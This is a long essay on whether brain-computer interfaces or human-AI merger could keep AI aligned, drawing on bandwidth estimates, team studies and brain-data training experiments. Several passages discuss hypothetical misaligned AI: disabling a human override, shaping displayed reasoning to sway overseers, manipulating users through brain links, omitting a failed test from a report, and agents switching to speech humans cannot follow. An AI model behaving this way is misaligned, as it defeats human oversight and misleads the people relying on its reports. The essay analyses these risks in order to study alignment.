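| Cursor, Nick Wray (ElonX) | 10.39 bits per second | A grid of squares | Already subtracted from the score |
| Typing by attempted finger movements (Live in the Future) | 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute | Full keyboard with punctuation | No wrong words in 81 percent of test blocks |
| Attempted speech, 2023 (Willett and colleagues) | 62 words a minute | 125,000 words | 23.8 percent of words |
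| Attempted speech, 2025 (Card and colleagues) | 56 words a minute | 125,000 words | Under 1 percent of words in formal tests |

Between 2023 and 2025 the implants' speed hardly changed, but their errors nearly disappeared. This is a huge improvement for someone who wants to talk to their family. It does little for Musk's purpose, because the implants are still well below the normal speaking rate of around 150 words a minute.

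A comparison by Live in the Future puts the BrainGate speech system at about 14.7 bits per second. That figure is consistent with treating all 125,000 words as equally likely, which makes each word worth about 17 bits, and then subtracting some bits for errors. But English is very predictable. If a word has five characters and each carries about one bit of information, 56 words a minute is only 4.7 bits per second.

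The highest figure comes from a test on sheep. Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second for its Connexus device with a total delay of 56 milliseconds, and more than 100 with a delay of 11 milliseconds. The company calls this 10 to 20 times what BrainGate or Neuralink have demonstrated in clinical trials. The researchers played sounds to the sheep and measured how well the brain recordings identified them, so the test shows how much the hardware can read when the outside world supplies the signal. It doesn't measure how fast a person could choose what to say, because the sheep were only listening.

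Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 channels, and the company is targeting more than 3,000 in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028, according to McGill's *2026 Annual Report*. More channels should make decoding more accurate and let a device cover more of the brain. Whether they would make the user faster depends on how quickly people can decide what to send.

Links that don't require surgery could reach healthy people most easily, but they are currently the slowest type. Brainfingers, a device worn on the head, transmitted less than half a bit per second, under a tenth of the rate of a computer mouse on the same tasks. It is only one simple product, and Merge Labs hopes to do much better with ultrasound.

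### The ten-bit estimate

Zheng and Meister, both at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever the person is doing. They count only differences that matter to the task. Hitting a key slightly harder or blinking between two words doesn't change the text a typist produces, so neither adds information. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. Each character of English carries about one bit, because readers can guess much of what comes next, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

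People seem to be limited by how fast they think, not just by how fast their fingers move. Blindfolded speedcubing helps to separate the two, because competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and only then solve it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a recent record holder memorized the scrambled one in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Champions at memorizing a shuffled deck of cards reach 17.7 bits per second. Speedcubers also tend to split their time about equally between looking and moving, which would be odd if their minds were much faster than their hands.

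The number is approximate. Zheng and Meister list rates of about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. They give speech as 13 or 39, depending on how much of its predictability researchers remove. A ceiling of 50 would allow a useful fivefold gain over a typist, but Musk has talked of communicating 1,000 times faster.

Zheng and Meister call the feeling that much more goes on in our minds than we can express "the Musk illusion". A person could take any of about a thousand actions in the next second, and because each is available, it feels as though all of them could happen at once. In practice, a person takes them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could do as well with a telephone.

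They extend the argument to patients. A computer could describe a scene aloud to a blind person instead of sending raw images to their brain. Most paralyzed people can hear and speak, so they could direct a robot with a few words. On this view, very few users need a device that requires drilling through the skull.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue in a published comment that the limit applies to deliberate thought and leaves out the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarizes their claim that this control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told the New York Times that including movement control would give a far higher rate, but he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks (Zimmer, 2024). An implant that tapped into this faster system might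 make a robotic body move gracefully, but it would not help anyone understand an AI's plan sooner, because understanding a plan takes slow, deliberate thought.

Matt Angle makes perhaps the best case for fast interfaces, though he heads Paradromics and has a commercial interest in them. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera. A license plate contains only a few characters, but nobody could read it with an eight-pixel camera. Similarly, a device may need to record a great deal of brain activity to recover a slow stream of decisions reliably. That is why more electrodes are worth having even if Zheng and Meister are right.

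Angle also objects to treating decisions as the whole of experience. Even a crude description of a person's posture, with 14 groups of joints, ten positions each and ten updates a second, takes about 465 bits per second. Telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing, and few sighted people would trade their eyesight for a narrator. These are good reasons to build better prostheses. But he grants that, judged only on getting tasks done, present implants are already fast enough for people to control robot avatars through a chat window. He remarks that if the body can do far more than the mind can direct, the best candidate for replacement may be our thinking, which is discouraging for someone who wants to compete with AI.

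In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) distinguishes three things that people often lump together as "bandwidth": the signals a device can record, the brain states that software can decode, and what the user selects and confirms. A word may be active in someone's brain because they are about to say it, are reading it, or have just decided to keep it private. A better decoder will find more of these words, which gives the user more to accept or reject. Early gains can still be large because good predictions save the user many selections, but Jiang expects the gains to shrink as confirmation takes up more of the time.

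Jiang leaves open the possibility that a faster inner stream exists. Every rate on Zheng and Meister's list comes from people using their natural bodies, so none shows how fast a brain could send information without using the body. There is some indirect evidence against a faster stream. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, but the timing of their rhythms stayed much the same, possibly because brains had to match the speed of muscles.

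Implant users have so far reached the speed of a hand on a mouse. The ten-bit estimate predicts this, but imperfect decoders could also explain it. Hardware like the device Paradromics tested in sheep should allow a better test. If it can read 200 bits per second and the person using it still communicates at about the speed of speech, the limit is in the person. If a user sustained 100 bits per second, counting only what they meant to send, that would show that Zheng and Meister are wrong, but nobody has come close.

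### What eyes and screens already supply

Information also has to travel from the machine to the person. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits of a brain implant from a computer outside the body, at much less risk and expense. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, where a large region, the visual cortex, specializes in interpreting them. In Bostrom's view, the slow step is extracting meaning, and sending more data would not speed it up unless the rest of the brain improved as well.

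Xie and Alanwar trace the retina figure to recordings from guinea pigs. Recordings from seven types of cell led to an estimate of about 875,000 bits per second for the animal's whole retina, and scaling that up to the million output cells of a human eye gives roughly 10 million. A reader uses no more than about 45 bits per second from the page. Even if the retina estimate were ten times too high, the eye would deliver more than 20,000 times as much as the reader uses.

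An implant that writes to the brain would therefore add little for someone with working eyes, unless it can deliver information in a form the brain can use without further work. Jiang uses the piano to show why it would be hard to load a skill like a file, as supporters sometimes imagine. A pianist's skill includes the strength and reach of particular fingers, the timing of particular muscles, and corrections learned from thousands of mistakes, so one pianist's brain activity copied into another person would not fit the second person's hands. Stimulation might help people learn faster, but they would still have to practice. Jiang doesn't address whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas, so that possibility remains more open. Bostrom was doubtful about it too, because each brain represents such content in its own way, and a device would have to learn each user's code separately.

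### Why a constant gain runs out

Even if all these doubts are mistaken and a link makes its user twice as fast, the advantage disappears as soon as the AI becomes twice as capable, as niplav points out in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. niplav, a pseudonymous blogger who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, looked for a written account of how a merger would make AI safe and found none that answered this point.

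The argument works for any fixed gain. If an AI's capability doubles every d months, a g-fold gain gives people d × log2(g) months, because log2(g) is the number of doublings that make up the difference. The table uses METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and a more cautious 7.2 months.

| Gain in human speed | Time bought if AI doubles every 3.6 months | Time bought if AI doubles every 7.2 months |
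|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 100 times | 2 years | 4 years |
| 1,000 times | 3 years | 6 years |

METR's trend concerns task length, not speed or intelligence, so the table gives only a rough idea of the time involved. The pattern does not depend on the exact doubling time. Each tenfold improvement in people gives them the same short extension, however hard it was to achieve. Musk's most ambitious figure of 1,000 times, far above anything the ten-bit estimate allows, would add about three years at METR's pace.

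A fixed gain from a faster link would last only if AI stopped improving. A supporter could answer that links will keep improving too. If Neuralink met its targets of 3,000 channels in 2026 and 25,000 in 2028, its channel count would double about every eight months, which is slower than METR's trend. A user's useful output would also have to rise in step with the number of channels, which Jiang gives good reason to doubt.

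The comparison so far treats the person and the AI as rivals. In a merger they work together, and whether the person's gains multiply the machine's depends on whether the work has to wait for the person. For example, a task might need 10 minutes of human thought and 50 minutes of machine work. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the machine work takes half a minute and the whole task takes 10.5 minutes, nearly all of it human thought. An implant that doubles the person's speed cuts the total to 5.5 minutes. If the same AI also did the thinking, starting at the person's pace and becoming 100 times faster, the task would take 0.6 minutes, about nine times faster than with the implant.

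niplav describes the same reversal in general terms. While the AI is weaker than the person, the AI limits what the pair can do. Once it is stronger at most of the work, the person does. Speed is only part of the trouble, because the AI may also come to think in concepts that somebody has to translate before a human can follow them.

Xie and Alanwar measured how much worse AI systems already do when they work from research written for people. Scientists write papers for slow readers, turning a branching search into a single story and leaving out the failed experiments. When AI systems instead received a package containing the working code, the raw evidence and a record of the dead ends, their accuracy on questions about the research rose from 72.4 to 93.7 percent. Their success at reproducing results on one benchmark rose from 57.4 to 64.4 percent, a fairly modest gain.

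### Do people still add anything to strong AI?

People have tested this in chess for longer than in any other field. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He then promoted games in which each player could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to beat grandmasters who also used computers, and won the tournament. Kasparov credited their better process for working with the computers. He also wrote that a strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat a dedicated chess supercomputer.

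For some years after computers surpassed the best human chess player, a person working with a chess program could still improve on its play. Programs have since become so much stronger that a person who overrules one will usually make the move worse. In top-level correspondence chess, where the rules allow computer help and players have days for each move, nearly every game now ends in a draw. Bandwidth had little to do with this change, because a move takes only a few bits to enter and a faster connection would not have helped the player judge which move was better.

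Outside chess, the evidence is more mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone but, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI at a task, the team did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone.

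In one of the experiments, people sorting photographs of birds scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent and the AI 73 percent, but together they scored only 69 percent. Apparently only the people sorting birds knew when to trust the AI. Combining people with AI worked better for creating something, such as writing, than for making decisions, but there were far fewer studies of creative tasks and their average gain could have been due to chance.

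More recent studies used language models, mostly in medicine. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) tested 92 doctors on difficult cases about how to manage a patient. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference tools, but not measurably better than GPT-4 by itself. With so few participants, the comparison with GPT-4 alone could have missed a difference of several points in either direction.

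Members of the public did much worse. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong in a written medical scenario. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Many left out important symptoms or did not adopt the model's correct suggestion. A faster link would have delivered the same incomplete description sooner. An implant that let the AI detect what the user had forgotten to mention might have helped, but a chatbot that asked better questions would have helped too.

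There is also good evidence that people can still contribute. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) combined diagnoses from doctors and language models on more than 2,100 cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different kinds of mistakes. When the models missed a diagnosis, a doctor often gave the correct one. Nobody needed to think or communicate faster, since the study combined answers that people had already given.

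All these studies tested models much weaker than those of December 2026. Better models will move more tasks into the range where, in Vaccaro and colleagues' data, adding a person made the result worse. The diagnosis study suggests that people can still help after AI becomes better than them on average, because they can catch some of its errors. They help less as those errors become rarer and harder for people to recognize, and chess suggests that their contribution can shrink to almost nothing.

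### How competition could remove the human part

If the human part of a system slows it down and no longer improves its work, whoever runs the system has a reason to remove that part. Bostrom set out an extreme version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which minds run on computers and can hand over their mental functions to standard modules, one at a time. Minds that replaced their slow, expensive parts with efficient modules would prosper and multiply, while those that kept humor, play or the love of music for their own sake would fall behind. Competition could eventually produce a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings left in it.

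This goes well beyond brain implants, and whether the efficient modules would lack consciousness is an open question. But the selection it describes requires only that companies and armies prefer the faster system, even if no one wishes to harm the people it replaces. Merging with AI does not by itself protect people from this, because a rival can buy the same AI and use it without connecting it to a human brain.

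In early 2025, two voice agents at a hackathon began a conversation in English. Once each had confirmed that the other was an AI, they switched to modem-like sounds that no human could follow. The example shows how easily a designer can drop human-speed communication when no person needs to listen. It isn't evidence of what AI systems want, because their developers had built them to switch. Zheng and Meister expect a similar change on the roads, which engineers built for drivers who process about 10 bits per second. They suggest that when the last human driver retires, people could rebuild the roads for much faster machines, and humans would then be too slow to use them safely.

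The pressure to remove people from decisions will vary a great deal between activities. In automated trading, waiting a second for a person to approve each order would ruin the business. In a drug trial that follows patients for six years, a week of human deliberation adds about 0.3 percent to the total time. Keeping people involved adds little delay wherever something other than thinking sets the pace. Competitive pressure is also weaker when a firm has few rivals or its customers prefer to deal with a person.

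### Supplying goals and permission

The best reply in favor of a merger is that people may not need to think as fast as AI if their role is to decide what the system is for and what it may do. In most of life, somebody has to decide what the goal is. Chess is an exception because its rules fix the goal, so a player who cannot find better moves has nothing else to contribute.

Jiang's account of the body gives this reply some support. A person decides to turn one face of a Rubik's cube, and the muscles, spinal cord and sense of touch carry out the details faster and more precisely than the conscious mind could. A person could similarly direct a capable, very fast AI with a slow stream of choices, and 10 bits per second would be plenty for saying what they want.

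Giving an AI permission to act is more demanding than giving it goals, because permission has to keep up with events. Ball describes one person directing the equivalent of a thousand AI workers. If each wrote one 500-word report a day, the director would have 500,000 words to read daily, which would take 35 hours at the usual nonfiction reading speed of 238 words a minute. A link that doubled reading speed would cut this to 17.5 hours, still more than a working day, and the next doubling of the AI's output would bring it back to 35. The director therefore has to rely on summaries and trust whatever writes them.

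*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) turns this into a simple model. In the model, an implant can add any amount of computing power to a person, but consent is valid only if the person's own brain does the thinking behind it. The information passing between brain and machine cannot exceed what the brain can process, so the capacity to consent has a fixed limit while the AI's ability grows exponentially. The AI eventually passes that limit, and a better machine on the user's side cannot raise it. Kitamura offers no data to support this, and the result follows almost directly from the assumption about consent. Someone who thinks a person can validly delegate small decisions, as a patient does to a surgeon, will set the limit much higher.

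At this scale, requiring a person's permission probably works only if the person delegates most decisions. They would approve policies and a few important actions, and leave the rest to the machine. This requires good judgment about which actions are important. A screen and keyboard can transmit an approval as well as an implant can.

Rules can keep people involved even where competition would remove them. Organizers of StarCraft matches between people and AI have limited the AI to human speed. Chess tournaments ban computer help, and human chess is thriving even though a phone can beat the world champion. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. So the faster system need not win if those involved agree on the rules and can detect cheating.

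A game organizer can disqualify a player who breaks the rules, but it is much harder to stop a company or an army from leaving people out when doing so gives it a large advantage. It is harder still if a person keeps a formal role but approves everything. Bostrom thought that only a singleton, a single highest-level authority for the whole world, could reliably restrain this kind of competition. Buterin's worry about a Big Brother would apply to such an authority.

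Rules of this kind would protect people with or without implants, because they limit the machine or reserve a decision for a human. Goals also take few bits to send. One sentence may be enough to direct an AI that is already trying to do what its user means, but a faster link will do little to make an AI with other aims safer, as niplav argues.

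## Whether connecting a brain to an AI gives the AI human goals

A supporter could reply that an AI that has truly merged with a person is part of that person, and so has no aims but theirs. Premise 3 might then hold even if the link were slow. A person who shared one mind with a superintelligence could still influence it, much as hunger influences people who are clever enough to ignore it.

### The AI as a third layer of the mind

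The best-known version of this idea is Musk's, which the blogger Tim Urban explained in a 2017 Wait But Why post, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. The limbic system, a group of structures deep in the brain, deals with hunger, fear and other drives, while the cortex does most of the thinking. Musk proposes adding AI as a third layer that "feels like it's part of you".

People already experience the first two layers as one self. Someone who needs lunch says "I'm hungry" and doesn't attribute the hunger to their limbic system. Musk expects that people would likewise feel they had solved a problem themselves when their AI solved it, and that a disagreement with the AI would feel like an internal debate. Urban found this hard to imagine. He kept picturing a voice in his head, which still seemed like a separate system, until one night he became convinced that the AI would be him.

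All of this describes what the person would feel, not what the AI would pursue. An AI could feel like part of its user without sharing the user's goals. That would arguably be worse than an ordinary chatbot with the wrong goals, because the AI's suggestions would seem like the user's own ideas, so the user would have less reason to check them.

The comparison with the limbic system doesn't settle the matter either because, as niplav objects, the limbic system is not a more intelligent agent than the cortex with different goals of its own. A supporter could reverse the comparison and say that the AI would serve the cortex as the cortex serves the limbic system. The cortex is more intelligent, yet it spends much of its time working out how to meet needs such as hunger. This is a better argument, since it shows that a more capable system can serve a less capable one. But the cortex and the limbic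 system grow from the same genes in the same body, and neither can survive without the other. Even so, they conflict often enough that people overeat and miss deadlines. A company trains its AI separately, for its own purposes, and the AI could keep running after its user had died.

The idea that connecting a brain to an AI gives the AI human goals is most plausible for hardware that works like a brain. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy discussed this in a 2015 survey of responses to AI risk, which a reader quotes in the comments on niplav's essay. They thought an extension that shared the brain's basic architecture and gradually became part of the brain might leave its user with roughly human values. Connecting a brain to programs very unlike it could change how the brain works and give the person "cyborg values" instead. Today's language models are very unlike brains. The survey also reports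 Hugo de Garis's objection that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part would hardly matter.

### Four ways a merger could shape an AI's goals

If a shared feeling of selfhood isn't enough, a merger needs some way for the person's brain to affect what the AI pursues. niplav described several.

The most direct approach is to use the person as a judge. The AI presents possible outcomes, a device reads how desirable the person finds each one, and the AI looks for ways to bring about those with the highest ratings. This works only if the reading matches what the person would want after thinking it over, even for outcomes they cannot fully picture. niplav doubts that the brain stores its final goals separately from its habits and its views about how to achieve things, so a device may not be able to read those goals on their own. People also get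 excited about plans they later regret. And an AI that seeks high readings can get them by making an outcome look better than it is.

A merger could also replace the parts of an AI most likely to go wrong with human thinking. A person with an implant might do all the long-term planning and leave only short-term steps to the machine. Humans could also supply the AI's predictions of how other people will behave, so that the AI itself would not need to understand people well enough to manipulate them. Both ideas assume that engineers can find and remove the dangerous part, but language models have no separate planning component, because training spreads their abilities across billions of numbers. A system meant for short-term steps might also learn to plan ahead if that helped it with those steps. A human planner would also be slow, which would give competitors a reason to do without one.

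A third possibility is to let the person override the AI, so that a signal from the brain can stop or replace an action. This should work for an AI that accepts correction and for one too weak to resist it. But niplav expects a capable AI with other goals to be under strong pressure to remove the override, much as Russell expects such a machine to resist being switched off. The method works best when the AI already has acceptable goals and so needs the least correction.

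Closer supervision seems the most promising of the four. In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Burns examines whether brain interfaces could let people oversee advanced AI in real time and step in sooner. In niplav's version, the AI takes only actions its overseer would approve of, and the overseer follows its reasoning as it happens and notices, for instance, an attempt to hide information. This works only if the reasoning the overseer sees is the reasoning that produces the action and uses concepts a human can follow, and a brain link guarantees neither. An AI that understood its overseer well might even shape what it displayed in order to influence them.

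### A faster conversation with the same AI

niplav's main objection applies to all four methods. Someone at a keyboard can already rate an AI's answers, study its inner workings and test how it behaves. An implant might let them do these things faster, but it doesn't give them anything new to do. If none of these activities makes an AI safe at typing speed, there is little reason to expect that they will at a higher speed, and any fixed gain runs out as the AI improves.

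A comment in the forum discussion *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* questions the assumption that AI is dangerous because it struggles to understand human values. The commenter sees alignment as the problem of aiming an AI at any goal at all. An AI might know exactly what its user wants and still pursue something else, as a fraudster does with a victim. More information from the user's brain would improve the AI's understanding, but it might not make the AI pursue the user's goals.

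The objection is weaker when the brain contains something useful that the person cannot express. Someone may feel uneasy about a plan without being able to explain why, in speech or typing. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether brain recordings can capture that unease.

### Why an AI might work around the person

A merger could also make an AI with the wrong goals more dangerous. If the user can interfere with what the AI is trying to do, the AI has a reason to bypass the user or change the user's mind. niplav reaches this conclusion by assuming the AI is a maximizer, which always takes whichever action best achieves its goal. The conclusion is uncertain because a less single-minded AI might tolerate interference. But people who want a merger as protection are usually worried about an AI that pursues its goals relentlessly, and the argument is strong for that kind of AI.

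Writing to the brain would make it easier for the AI to influence the person. People have some defenses against persuasion because humans have been trying to manipulate each other with words since language began. niplav argues that the brain has no comparable defenses against hostile signals that reach its neurons directly.

An AI connected to a brain could harm its user without being hostile. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) considers an AI whose goal is ordinary, such as maximizing engagement. With access to the user's brain activity, it might learn to nudge their moods or choices in ways that increased engagement but didn't benefit them. The user might not notice, or might later explain the choice as their own. If the device could both read and write brain activity, the brain and the AI would keep influencing each other, which could alter the brain's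 circuits over time. This warning rests on general reasoning, not on a case in which an AI has done this.

A device that only reads brain activity would remove the most direct danger, but the AI could still learn a great deal about its user's psychology and use that knowledge through an ordinary screen. Developers could instead let the device write only a few simple signals to one part of the brain, but niplav points out that this would make the link less useful. With either restriction, supporters would lose much of what they want from a merger.

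Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk, wrote that to create an aligned AI through a brain link, people would basically need an aligned AI to link with. If they had one, they wouldn't need the merger to make it safe, and if they still wanted to merge for other reasons, the AI could help them do it later. His remark also appears in the comments on niplav's essay.

### Recording brains to train AI

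The best reply to these objections is that brain interfaces could help with alignment without a merger. niplav cites Robert Long, who in 2021 distinguished three uses of brain interfaces: enhancing human intelligence, merging people with AI, and helping with alignment. For the third use, volunteers could judge an AI's answers while wearing a device that records from the brain but does not write to it. They would then take the device off, and developers would use the recordings in training.

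This approach could start with existing equipment. That is an advantage because participants in a 2023 workshop (*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*) warned that new neurotechnology hardware might take so long to develop that AI with general human-level abilities would arrive first. Collecting the arguments made niplav about 1.5 times as hopeful about brain interfaces as before, but still less hopeful than about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

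*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for using brain data. Developers train AI mainly on what people do, such as what they write and which answers they prefer. A system can learn to imitate this behavior through shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar situations. Brain recordings might reveal some of how people make decisions, so developers could train an AI to make decisions in a more human way. The recordings would be most useful for judgments that people find hard to label or explain, as with moral questions and social intuition.

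Brain recordings would also have to be worth the cost, because behavior is much cheaper to collect. Mineault and colleagues think brain data could be justified if it revealed something that behavior cannot, or if it provided more information per dollar. They take the estimate of 10 bits per second for human behavior as the rate to beat. In the results they collected, electrodes in the brain reached 13.3 bits per second for speech, and fMRI, which uses a large scanner to track blood flow in the brain, reached about 7 for text. Spelling with EEG, which records through electrodes on the scalp, reached 1.3. A wearable method called fNIRS, which tracks blood flow with infrared light, reached 0.08, less than a hundredth of the target. The equipment that is easiest for volunteers to wear therefore tends to provide the least information.

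As of 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of no clear case in which brain data had made an AI better in a way directly relevant to safety. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) had come closest to testing whether it could, in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They trained three language models on moral questions, on fMRI recordings of people reasoning about morality, or on both. The models' internal activity did not resemble the brain data significantly more after training than before. The models were small by current standards and there was little brain data, so the result doesn't rule out success on a larger scale.

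Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a way to build brain data into the training that companies already use. Training would push a model toward answers with a high average score on this formula:

score = r(x, y) + α × B(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x))

Here x is the request and y is the model's answer. r is a score that a separate model predicts from people's past ratings. B is a signal from brain regions involved in judging value, and α sets how much it counts. The last term compares the answer's probability under the new model, π, with its probability under the original model, π₀. It penalizes the new model for drifting too far from the original, by an amount that depends on β.

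Training involves far more answers than anyone could read inside a scanner, so another model would usually have to predict B from earlier recordings. The AI would then learn to give answers that score well on predicted brain data. Ratings already have this problem, because an AI can learn to exploit errors in the predicted score. Brain data might help if its errors were different, so that an answer scored too highly by one prediction was not also scored too highly by the other. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, wants brain data to complement ratings and accepts that the method still needs experiments.

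### What the experiments have found

Since 2025, several groups have let brain signals influence an AI, though in much simpler ways. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from ten healthy people who each judged 130 AI-generated images. Their software predicted from the recordings, with 81 percent accuracy, whether a person was satisfied with an image. When it detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the request and the image generator tried again. With images from GPT-4o, the share that satisfied the viewer rose from 65 to 92 percent.

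Retrying alone could explain most of this gain. Suppose that every new image had the same 65 percent chance of satisfying the viewer, and that the software was equally accurate at identifying satisfied and unsatisfied viewers. About 89 percent of the images it accepted would be satisfactory, even if rewriting the request had no effect. The rewriting probably did help a weaker generator, Stable Diffusion XL, which improved from 3 to 28 percent, compared with the 13 percent that the same calculation gives for retrying alone. But the language model received only a signal that the viewer was unhappy, not information about what was wrong with the image.

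A button could have supplied the same information more reliably. If the two answers are equally common, an EEG reading that is right 81 percent of the time carries about 0.3 bits, while a correct button press carries one bit. The EEG is valuable for people who cannot press a button, whom Zhang and colleagues hope to help. The experiment did not retrain the image generator, so it could not have changed the generator's objective.

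Experiments with robots go further, because brain signals affect what the robot learns. A robot that learns by trial and error learns slowly if it is rewarded only for completing the task. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) added to the reward an EEG signal that people produce without effort when they see a mistake. A simulated arm had to carry a can past several obstacles. Late in training, it succeeded in 0 percent of attempts when rewarded only for finishing and penalized for collisions, 39 percent with the EEG signal added, and 54 percent with a detailed reward that an engineer designed.

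The best weight to give the brain signal is unclear. In a similar task, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) reported a success rate of 22 percent without the signal and 37 percent at a weight of 0.3. At 0.5, the highest weight tested, the success rate fell to 14 percent, apparently because the arm had become too cautious. The arm had the fewest collisions at that weight but seldom finished the task. In Kim's thesis, a weight of 0.7 worked best. Results varied widely from run to run in both studies, so these differences are uncertain.

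Both studies replayed EEG from the same 12 people, who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment. None of them saw the simulated arm, so the recordings could not contain anyone's opinion of what it did. The results suggest that an AI can learn from a signal as noisy as EEG, but they don't show that it can pick up a person's preferences this way.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used an fNIRS headband to record the brain activity of 25 people as they interacted with an AI, watching or steering a simulated robot arm and characters in two simple video games. Software then estimated the AI's performance from the recordings. Its average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 67 percent for two grades of performance and 46 percent for three. Software trained on some people did not work well on others,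 but adding a small amount of data from the new person improved the scores considerably.

A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used recordings from 21 people to train the robot arm. The brain signal helped the arm learn when it adjusted the arm's estimates of how useful each action was, but only in the early stages of training. Adding the signal to the reward, roughly what Donoso proposes for language models, made little or no difference. The gains shrank when the researchers added random errors to the signal, which is good evidence that the arm was learning something from it.

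However, the researchers, rather than the participants, decided what counted as good performance. They graded each action by comparing it with what nearly optimal programs would have done, and trained the software to recover those grades from the brain data. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the grades may not match what the participants thought. The brain recordings were therefore a noisy way of passing on the researchers' own goal. This makes sense in a first test, which needs a known answer to check the results against. For alignment, though, the recordings would have to supply a goal that nobody had managed to write down.

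Other researchers train models to predict brain activity, hoping to make them more humanlike. In *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) trained a model to predict activity in a brain region that helps people understand social interactions, using fMRI recordings of six people watching the sitcom *Friends*. The model became better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, including ones other than *Friends*. It did not improve at recognizing emotions or sentiment in videos of people talking to a camera.

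Work on speech and language also finds changes in skill. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that brain-tuning improved models' match with brain activity by up to 50 percent and made them better at tasks that involve meaning. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that removing a model's match to brain data made it worse at language. A model that notices sarcasm is less likely to misread an instruction, but it may also be better at noticing when someone has doubts and needs more persuading.

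### A result that would show a link improves alignment

A convincing experiment could begin with three copies of one model. Developers would train the first on people's ratings and the second on ratings plus brain recordings from similar volunteers, with the same budget for each. They would train the third on ratings and recordings that no longer matched the answers, to check that any improvement in the second came from the content of the brain data.

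The test would then need situations that differ from training and in which the answer people quickly approve is not the one they endorse after careful examination. For example, a model might get a better rating for a piece of software by leaving a failed test out of its report. If the model trained on real brain data reported the failure more often than the other two, that would be evidence of better goals and not just greater skill. The advantage would also have to persist in more capable models, since those are the ones for which people would most need the method to work.

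Success would justify recording volunteers, but not yet a merger. A merger would be justified only if an AI behaved better while connected to a person than the same AI does when that person supervises it through a screen, and if it left the person's override alone in tests where disabling the override would earn a higher score. The experiments with images and robots tested neither condition.

The first tests of whether a connected AI adopts human goals should use devices that only read from the brain. If the AI could also write to the brain, the two might come to agree because the AI had adopted the person's goals or because the person had adopted the AI's. A researcher who measured only how often they agreed would count both as success. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to record the person's judgments before connecting the device and ask the same questions again after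 disconnecting it.

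## Enhancing human minds through biology or brain emulation

People could also become more capable without connecting themselves to an AI. Biotechnology or brain emulation would raise human intelligence, and the enhanced people would either work out how to align a superintelligence or make enough progress on their own that nobody would need to build one. This approach avoids the question of whether a linked AI would adopt human goals. But its supporters have to show that human intelligence can rise far enough and soon enough, and that more intelligent people would make the world safer.

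### Why supporters also want a halt to AI

The best-known version of the argument for enhancement comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AI alignment looks solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who believed they were learning to make gold. Overconfidence usually does limited damage because experiments expose the error and someone tries again, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second try with a superintelligence. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would recognize their own mistakes well enough to be right the first time.

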